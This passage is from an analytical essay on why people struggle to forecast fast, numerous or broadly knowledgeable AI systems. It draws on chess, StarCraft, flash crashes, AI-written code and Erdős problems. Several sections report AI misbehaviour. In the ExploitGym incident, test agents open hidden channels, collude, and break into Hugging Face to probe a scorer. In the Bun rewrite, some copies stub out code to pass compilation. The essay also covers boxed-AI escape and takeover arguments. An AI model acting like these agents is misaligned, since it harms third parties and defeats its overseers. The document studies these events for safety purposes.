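However, the escape plan need not be beyond human understanding. Readers find the argument persuasive because they can imagine finding a way out themselves, and if they can, so could the keepers. The keepers can also look for weaknesses in the house before they lock anyone in. A thousand people searching for a year would put in a thousand years of thought, which the captive would match in just under nine hours. How much the captive would gain by thinking for longer depends on the house. If there are only a few ways out, the searchers may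 have already found them all.

The captive's speed also helps it less when its plan depends on the outside world. *Superintelligence 5* notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Suppose the captive wants to talk a keeper into opening the door, and the keeper takes 30 seconds to answer each message. The captive has 347 days to compose every reply, but it can test its ideas on the keeper only 120 times an hour. The keepers could slow it down further by answering once a day.

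Vinge's argument is therefore strong against keepers who plan to watch the captive and step in when it does something suspicious, but weaker against keepers who limit in advance what it can do. It also assumes that a way out exists. Even with a million years to think, the captive could not beat a competent opponent at tic-tac-toe or escape a house with no exit.

### How extra time becomes strength

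So far, the fast agent has made the same choices as a slow one, only sooner. But an agent can also use its speed to think longer about each choice, and then it may choose better. A chess program, for example, works out which positions could follow each move, then which could follow those. If looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by b, then looking d moves ahead takes time proportional to b^d. Doubling the time therefore lets the program look log 2 / log b moves further ahead, which is one move if b = 2 and half a move if b = 4.

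Elo ratings measure chess strength. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points. Chess programs gain rating points when they have more time, but later doublings of that time tend to add fewer points than earlier ones. In an invented example, the first doubling might add 70 points and each later one 10% less than the one before.

| Extra thinking time | Doublings | Rating gained | Expected score against the same program without the extra time |
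|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 70 | 60% |
| 32 times | 5 | 287 | 84% |
| About 1,000 times | 10 | 456 | 93% |
| About 1 million times | 20 | 615 | 97% |

On these assumptions, the first thousandfold increase takes the program from an even match to a 93% score, and the second adds only four percentage points. An observer should therefore expect a much faster agent to be stronger, but not in proportion to its speed. She should also expect some of her late forecasts to go wrong, since the agent has time to find moves she would not find in 3 hours.

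Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can also use extra time. It usually improves their results in mathematics and programming, although *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* lists cases in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. The benefit depends heavily on whether the model can check its work. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a programming problem on each independent attempt. If an automatic test recognises correct solutions, a model with time for ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Without a test, it may have ten answers and no better than a 20% chance of choosing a correct one. Speed alone would therefore make a system much stronger at programming than at business strategy, which has no such test.

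Quality is at issue when we ask how far a speed advantage can go and whether enough speed would ever amount to better judgement. In practice, speed and quality are hard to tell apart, because a system that wins may have had better ideas or just carried out ordinary ones faster.

### AlphaStar with and without its speed

In the computer game StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time, so how fast they give orders matters as well as how well they plan. In January 2019 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that had beaten two professional players. DeepMind claimed that it played at about human speed. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, many observers complained that it won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any person could.

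AI Impacts thinks the complaint is mostly correct, but warns that the usual measure, actions per minute, does not settle it. Many of a person's actions may achieve nothing in a fight, and a program's clicks may be more accurate. The comparison must also account for how each side moves the camera around the map. Two players with the same actions per minute can therefore have very different control over a battle.

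DeepMind then restricted the program. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that the game's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing them changes the nature of the game. The new version had to view the map through a camera, as people do. Vice reported that it could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, with a delay of 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting on it. Its peak action rate was substantially lower than that of human players. Dario Wünsch, a professional player, said its control was excellent and precise but did not feel superhuman.

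The restricted AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster, the top league. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* put it in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on the European servers, or about 135 people, and noted that it could not beat the very best. It therefore kept most of its ability when its speed was limited, although it no longer looked unbeatable.

The two versions differed in other ways, so nobody can attribute the whole change to speed. The later one had about ten more months of development. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* points out that it played all three of the game's races, whereas the January version had played only one. A fairer test would set the same program against the same opponents, with and without the restrictions. One human opponent had already deceived AlphaStar in a live match in early 2019, a sign that fast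 control was hiding weaker strategy.

In StarCraft, a fast program can also beat a player who correctly forecasts its moves. She may see exactly where it is about to attack but be unable to move her units in time. Better forecasting would not help her, because she is losing to the program's speed.

### Price crashes that last less than a second

Computers in financial markets have been acting faster than people can react for many years. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued that this had produced a new kind of market behaviour, not just a faster version of the old kind. In an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they looked for moments when a share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds.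 They found 18,520 of these crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, or about twelve per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds each.

By comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice something and react. Johnson and colleagues found that the distribution of price jump sizes changed at around these durations. The sizes of jumps longer than a second followed a power law, a distribution in which events become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. The power law no longer fit when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They interpreted this as the point where people stop taking part and only machines trade.

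They explained the jumps with a model in which N traders all watch the last m price movements and follow simple strategies. The model contains 2^(m+1) different strategies, so the number of strategies per trader is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

A program that must act within milliseconds has no time to process a long history, so m, the number of past movements it uses, is small. If 1,000 programs each use the last four movements, there are only 32 strategies, and about 31 programs share each one, so they buy and sell in crowds without coordinating. If they used the last twelve movements, there would be 8,192 strategies and hardly any crowding. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings four times as large with crowding, but only twice as large without it.

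If this is right, speed made each program simpler and the market as a whole more erratic. But the researchers did not know who had made the trades, and they acknowledged that they might need that information to choose between their explanation and others. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) offered another explanation in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. They found that in at least 60% of the events they studied, a single order caused the largest part of the price change. A large order placed when few others are offering to trade uses up the best offers and makes the price jump, whether a person or a machine placed it.

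The group's follow-up supports this account. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 events among 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and 1,461 among 100 such stocks in 2021. The increase is partly due to a single day, 28 January 2021, when American Airlines shares alone had 444 events as speculators rushed to buy back stock they had bet against. In both years, the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, a sign that few people were offering to trade. Most events came just after the main session opened at 9:30 or just after it closed at 4:00.

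An observer could therefore predict fairly well when such crashes are likely, but could not predict a particular crash or intervene once it had begun. There is also little reason to think the crashes were part of anyone's plan, so they are not a case of strategic unpredictability.

In one narrow respect, the machines in these markets were about as fast as Vinge's captive. Johnson and colleagues mention a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, so in the second that a person takes to react, it could have prepared about 1.35 million trades, one after another. A speed ratio of a million is alarming only when the fast system can also think of something worth doing with the time, and this chip could only prepare trades, not plan an escape.

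Since nobody can intervene within a second, the people who run a market have to decide beforehand how to respond to a crash and have a machine carry out the response, for example by stopping trading after a large fall. *Superintelligence 5* describes the same kind of advance planning in a shop. An employee can stop a shoplifter as quickly as anyone could, but only because the company has already spent months or years working out its procedures. Such planning protects against the kinds of trouble the planners thought of.

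### Code that people have no time to read

Software companies now face a slower version of the same problem. Programmers usually submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

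By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
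| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, and the number without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245.

The company could already delay changes, since a pull request can wait as long as its reviewer needs. But it had too few reviewers for the volume, and instead of letting the queue grow, it sent more of the work to automated reviewers and let people approve more changes without comment. A pause gives observers time to forecast what a change will do, but it doesn't help if they approve the change without checking it properly because hundreds of others are waiting.

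The company has seen no obvious damage from this so far. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that their measures would miss many defects and maintenance problems. They studied only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools and whose developers chose when to start using them, so other companies may see different results.

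A larger and faster example comes from Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He merged the result into the main codebase 11 days after starting, and he thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that the AI agents produced the first full draft in about two days, so most of the time was spent making it work.

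At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful reader can check 10 lines a minute, keeping up would have taken 130 people. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to read the million lines that the finished change added. Much of the speed came from running about 64 copies of Claude at once, but each copy still wrote roughly 20 lines a minute, about twice as fast as one such reader could check.

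Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448, and had at least two other copies of Claude look for faults in each piece of work. He also read a lot of the code himself, but did not try to foresee or read every line. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that produced it. He did this early on when the copies interfered with one another's files, and later when some of them got code to compile by replacing the difficult parts with empty stand-ins.

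He could work this way because he knew what the result should be. The new version had to behave like the old one, and Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. An engineer who asked for an entirely new product would have had no such standard and would have had to judge a million unfamiliar lines of code some other way.

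Even so, the tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, and his team has since fixed them all. In one, the Rust version looked almost the same as the Zig version, but a line that updated part of the program sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases. The program worked while developers were testing it, but the line never ran in the released version.

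## Many copies working together

Jarred Sumner could direct the 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun because he had written their instructions. Forecasting what copies will do is harder when there are thousands of them, and harder still when they organise themselves. The extreme case is Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but forecasts can already fail for much smaller groups. The copies may try more options than an observer can list, or divide a plan so that no single copy holds all of it. They may also behave in a group in ways that no copy does when tested alone.

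### Searching in parallel

Suppose a building has a weak point that only one burglar in a thousand would think of. A security adviser who lists what a burglar is likely to try will leave it out, and against a single burglar she will almost always be right. Against a thousand burglars who think independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

Against ten thousand burglars, the chance is more than 99.99%. None of them is cleverer than the first, but if they talk to one another, only one has to find the weak point.

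If the building has 500 weak points of this kind, the adviser can still expect the thousand burglars to find about 316 of them, although she could not name any of them beforehand. She could also hire a thousand people to search the building first. They would not need better judgement than the burglars, because her problem is a shortage of searchers.

### Conventions that no copy brought with it

A group can also settle on a behaviour that none of its members had at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points otherwise. Each copy remembered only its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

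The experimenters ran the game with four models. With three of them, the whole group agreed on one letter within 15 rounds, while the least advanced, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. A simple mathematical model of such games reproduced this agreement, so an observer could have predicted that a convention would form.

She would have had more trouble predicting which letter a group would settle on. The mathematical model gives every letter the same chance, but groups settled on some letters much more often than others. When the list included the whole alphabet, they settled on A, for the obvious reason that single copies already preferred it. But on a ten-letter list without A, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 still favoured particular letters, even though single copies showed no significant preference in their first choice.

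Ashery and colleagues found the cause in a simpler game with two letters, such as M and Q. A copy that matched its partner in its first encounter kept the same letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. The bias appeared only in the third encounter. After one pair of failures, a copy chose M 84.8% of the time, but when M and Q were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An unbiased copy would have made these two choices equally often. Once copies lean towards M, more of their encounters match on M, and each match leads both partners to keep it.

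An observer who tests a fresh copy will miss the bias, because it depends on what the copy remembers. With two letters and five remembered encounters, there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible memories to test, and with ten letters there are 10 billion. It would be much easier to run the whole group several times and count which letter wins.

The experimenters also planted copies that always used a rival letter. These dissenters converted the other copies if they exceeded a critical share of the group; otherwise the group stayed mixed. Laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, but among the language models the threshold depended on the letter, and it took more dissenters to overturn a letter that groups tended to favour. An observer who saw only that all the copies agreed could not tell whether their letter was one that groups favoured, so she could not tell how stable the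 agreement was.

Either letter served the copies' aim of matching, so their unpredictability gave them no strategic advantage, as in tic-tac-toe.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger group formed in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of cybersecurity skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing, but about 1,200 of the agents in this test found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

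Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

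The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent near the end of its run passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more time left. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

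Even the coordinator had no plan for the break-in. It was working on other projects, and other agents on the board started the search for a way into Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, another agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that time took part. An observer who had read all the coordinator's assignments on 9 July would have learned a lot about the group, but little about what most of its agents would be doing two days later.

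The agents did not always coordinate well. They developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's proposals, but sometimes overwrote one another's work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

### What the agents wanted

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An observer who knew this could have predicted fairly well which agents would look for a way around the rules, though not which workaround they would find.

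Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any improperly obtained answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The investigators' evidence includes the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or attempts for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

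In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not read the records. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out. An observer who knew how the scoring worked and expected the agents to do whatever served them best would have predicted no break-in. The attack therefore meets only part of the definition of strategic unpredictability, because the agents were pursuing an aim but a false belief led them to take an unnecessary step.

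Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information, so a forecast that each agent would protect its own score would also have been wrong. One agent promised to end its run early, tried to delay by two hours, and gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word. OpenAI thinks the models first learned to cooperate this way through an official collaboration tool that it trains them to use, that they carried the habit over to improvised channels, and that training then reinforced it.

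Working in a group also changed how agents treated their own doubts. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Testing one isolated agent cannot reveal this effect, because the agent has no peers to cite as a reason to continue. Sometimes the group restrained an agent instead. When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent did not send the email.

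### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI staff had seen earlier versions of the coordination that the company describes as unexpected. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the same software store, and late that month an internal team saw one of them using the resulting message board. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found ExploitGym agents using the store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

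In early July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how significant the messages were. Some of its staff therefore knew what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered.

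OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, a week after it ended, even though the messages had been on its own systems all along. Having to coordinate is a weakness for any group, because members who can't agree without communicating leave something for an observer to read.

Messages and files arrived at nearly ten a minute, and a person reading one a minute would have needed about 29 working weeks to read them all. Many messages made little sense without their context. The investigators searched the records using about $400,000 worth of AI computing provided by OpenAI. Their AI assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that took some time to catch. The assistants were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that these copies had misled them.

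Raising an alarm takes much less reading than reconstructing what happened, because a single request for help is enough to show that supposedly isolated agents are in contact. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. The agents also made little effort to hide from people, and a group that disguised its messages would be harder to catch.

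### When copies think alike

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model. Copies of the same model often have the same ideas, so a thousand of them may search less widely than a thousand different people. Agents set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

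Statisticians have a formula for how much information n related cases provide about an average. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, they are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent cases. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth about five. This helps an observer who can test only a few copies, because each one tells her a lot about the rest.

The same correlation makes the group's total harder to predict. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 50% chance of joining a forbidden project. If they decide independently, the number that join will almost certainly be between 450 and 550. If they all respond in the same way, either none or all of them join. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 224 copies, compared with 16 if they decide independently. A similar effect appears in Johnson and colleagues' model of market crashes, where programs that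 share a strategy buy and sell in crowds.

An observer can reduce this uncertainty by testing a copy in the situation the group will face. For example, she could show it a message board full of requests from its peers and see whether it joins in. Since more than 90% of the active agents joined the attack, testing a few copies of the research model this way would probably have given OpenAI a useful warning.

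When many agents search in parallel, the best result matters more than the average one, so even a good forecast of the total can miss what matters. A random sample of 400 messages would show what share of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face, to within about five percentage points. But the break-in depended on one agent that found working passwords exposed on the internet and posted them for the others, and a sample will usually miss a find like that.

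### How well a team's performance can be predicted

More copies do not always make a stronger system. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. *Centralised* teams had a coordinator, *decentralised* teams discussed the task, and *hybrid* teams combined the two approaches. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent.

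| Type of task | Success of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
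| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and teams used their budget on messages about things a single agent could look up immediately.

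From these results Kim and colleagues built a formula that uses features such as the model's ability, the number of tools a task requires and how well one agent does alone. It picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates, and it worked less well on kinds of task that were not in the data used to build it. An observer could therefore often identify the best structure for a team without being able to predict how well the team would do.

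The study also suggests a limit on team size. The number of reasoning steps grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, from 7.2 for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four had little capacity for its own reasoning. The ExploitGym agents avoided this limit because each had its own budget, so a larger group had more total computing power. The study's largest teams had nine agents and its newest models date from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how 1,200 current agents would perform together.

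### Whether numbers alone could overpower people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines could be dangerous without superhuman intelligence. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He estimates that whoever trained the first system with human-level ability could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human helpers and set up equipment where people could not easily reach it. He thinks that if they all wanted to overpower humanity, they might well succeed.

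The estimate depends on the ratio between the two amounts of computing. If the system took ten times as much computing to run, its owner could still run tens of millions of copies, which would outnumber any army. The argument therefore depends less on the exact figure than on whether the copies would share an aim and could act on it together.

In this argument, if the copies had enough people, money and machines on their side, they could win the final conflict even if humans foresaw and understood every move. A small country, or the slower player in StarCraft, may know exactly where a much stronger opponent will attack and still be unable to stop it.

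Before that point, people control the computers. If they foresaw that the copies would turn against them, they could run fewer copies or switch them off. Karnofsky's argument works only if people miss this danger, or see it and fail to act until it is too late. Missing it would mean misjudging the copies' aim, which is a different problem from failing to foresee their moves. OpenAI's response to the June alert shows how people could see the danger and fail to act, since its staff had found the message board and let the run continue.

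The Hugging Face incident supports one premise of the argument, that copies can organise themselves on a large scale without being told to. It gives less support to the rest of the argument. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to overpower anyone, and most of them stopped running early on 12 July, apparently because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

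The difficulty of coordinating many copies is a weaker objection than it first appears. Hundreds of millions of copies could not all consult one another, but they could pass orders down a chain of command, as an army does. Copies of one model might also need less discussion than soldiers if they already had the same aim. But they would also share weaknesses, so a deception that worked on one copy would probably work on many others.

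## Knowing more fields than any observer

A single copy of a language model knows something about more fields than any person could study, and factual knowledge was the highest-scoring ability in Prunty and colleagues' profiles. Even an observer with sound judgement and plenty of time may therefore fail to foresee a plan that depends on a fact she has never come across. Running more copies of the model adds no knowledge, because they all start out knowing the same things.

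### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

Arbital explains strong cognitive uncontainability with the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool their house. If somebody proposed running cool river water over nearby surfaces, they would understand the idea even if they had never thought of it. But if somebody showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they do not know how pressure affects a vapour. An air conditioner works by letting a fluid evaporate indoors, where it absorbs heat, and then using a compressor to make it condense outside, where it releases that heat.

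These people lack facts rather than intelligence. The example assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains it, since either would remove the difficulty. A minute of cold air would convince them that it works, without any physics. An observer who can't make sense of an agent's plan can likewise ask for a small trial or an explanation she can check. But a trial doesn't help if the agent can carry out the plan only once, and an explanation helps only if it is honest and she can follow it.

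### Where the missing fact is

She could also ask a panel of experts. How much they can help depends on who has the missing fact.

| What the plan relies on | Would the panel recognise the plan if they saw it? | Could they foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| A published fact that this observer doesn't know | Yes, if one of them knows the fact | Often, for the same reason |
| Published facts that nobody has combined | Usually, if the right experts examine it together | Only if they confer about the right question |
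| A fact that only the agent has found | Only after seeing its evidence or repeating its work | No |

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than a thousand open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was false. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

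Two young enthusiasts made a similar mistake that December when they announced an AI solution to Problem 333. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user of the site pointed out within hours that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. A large enough group of readers can quickly supply this kind of missing fact.

The classic example of an overlooked combination dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them, and a small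 controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Specialists in either subject could have understood the suggestion at once, but they had not been reading each other's papers.

### Twenty experts and 1,140 combinations

Suppose a plan might draw on any of 20 fields. A panel with one expert from each covers every field, but its members must confer to cover any of the 190 pairs of fields (20 × 19 / 2) or 1,140 sets of three (20 × 19 × 18 / 6).

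If every pair met for an hour, ten meetings could run at once and the panel would finish in 19 hours. If every set of three met for an hour, at most six meetings could run at once, so the panel would need at least 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

An hour would also be too short to cover a pair of fields. If each field had 1,000 results worth considering, there would be a million ways to combine one result from each of two fields, and 190 million across all 190 pairs. Real specialties are narrower than these fields, and dividing knowledge into 200 of them gives 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. A system that knows every field does not need to arrange meetings, but it still has to find the useful combination among all the others.

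Checking a finished plan takes far less work than predicting it. If the plan combines three fields, the observer needs one meeting of three experts instead of 1,140. She therefore gains a great deal if the agent has to submit its plan before acting, provided somebody can tell which experts to call.

### Domains whose rules people do not know

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would surprise people most in the domains whose rules they understand least. People can list the legal moves in chess, but they cannot list everything that is possible in biology or the human mind, because they do not know all the rules. An agent that knew more of those rules could do things that looked impossible. An air conditioner, for example, could look impossible to someone who did not know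 that gases cool as they expand.

People can know a field's rules without knowing all their consequences. Software and mathematics are good tests of this, because people wrote the rules. Programmers define what each instruction does, and every step of a proof has to follow from stated axioms. Yet the agents in the Hugging Face incident used a store of software packages as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended, and AI systems have recently surprised mathematicians several times.

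Knowing a field's rules does make a surprising answer easier to check. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can confirm that a proof is valid even if no mathematician would have thought of it. Nobody can check a new drug this way, because it may fail in the body for reasons that nobody yet knows. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore probably right that unknown rules make a plan harder to recognise or rule out. But a plan can be very hard to foresee even when people know every rule. Nobody seems to have compared domains to find out whether surprises are greater where the rules are unknown.

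### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Erdős got slightly more than n pairs from a square grid, and conjectured that the maximum was n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is fixed and greater than zero. In one worked version, ε is only about 6 × 10^(−38), but any fixed positive number refutes the conjecture.

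*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof and individual comments from nine mathematicians. These comments are the best evidence so far on whether specialists could have foreseen an AI system's approach, although the mathematicians wrote them after seeing the answer.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many larger number systems of this kind and classify them by a number called the degree. The model used an infinite sequence of these systems with ever higher degree. The theorems it needed to prove that suitable systems exist had already been published, but they belong to algebraic number theory, which most people working on the problem probably did not know well.

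Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, believes that if somebody had asked a group with the same expertise to look for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one in about the time the nine spent studying the AI's proof. But she also says that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group or to look for a counterexample. Somebody would have had to know already which experts to invite and what to ask them.

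Bloom lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet:

- spend significant time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had always believed
- think it worthwhile to extend the grid construction to other number systems
- know enough of the relevant number theory to finish the proof

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Breadth of knowledge explains only part of the surprise, because three of the four conditions concern where mathematicians spend their time and what they expect to work.

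Jacob Tsimerman's experience supports this. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems whose degree stayed within a fixed limit. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. According to Will Sawin, this approach looked unpromising because the natural extension of the method gives the same bound as Erdős's grid for any single number system. Trying a few systems would therefore not suggest that a whole sequence could do better.

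W. T. Gowers offers a way to measure how far experts were from the answer. He would take the shortest set of hints that lets an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits give about 1,000 possibilities and 30 bits about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample", continue with a general suggestion to extend the known construction, and end with Sawin's suggestion to let the degree increase.

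Gowers would assign more bits to a hint that contradicts what experts believe. If they thought the conjecture only 5% likely to be false, the hint to look for a counterexample would be worth log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits instead of 1. He suspects the full set of hints would be fairly short, though he says he is speculating. An observer could measure her own foresight the same way, by counting the hints a specialist needs before she can predict an agent's plan.

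The model's written reasoning would have supplied some of those hints. Arul Shankar reports that it spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample and went quickly through many ideas before settling on the crucial one. Someone following the reasoning could have seen early which answer it was aiming for, but not which idea would work.

A second AI system might also take the panel's place. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The system's developers chose the problem after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew it was worth trying.

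Something similar happened after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented more results in August 2026. According to a comment thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two other models then proved one of these results in ordinary chat sessions. Much of the difficulty may be in knowing what to ask.

Specialists also learn from a surprise. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture. Once someone publishes a useful combination, experts can try it elsewhere and should find similar plans easier to foresee.

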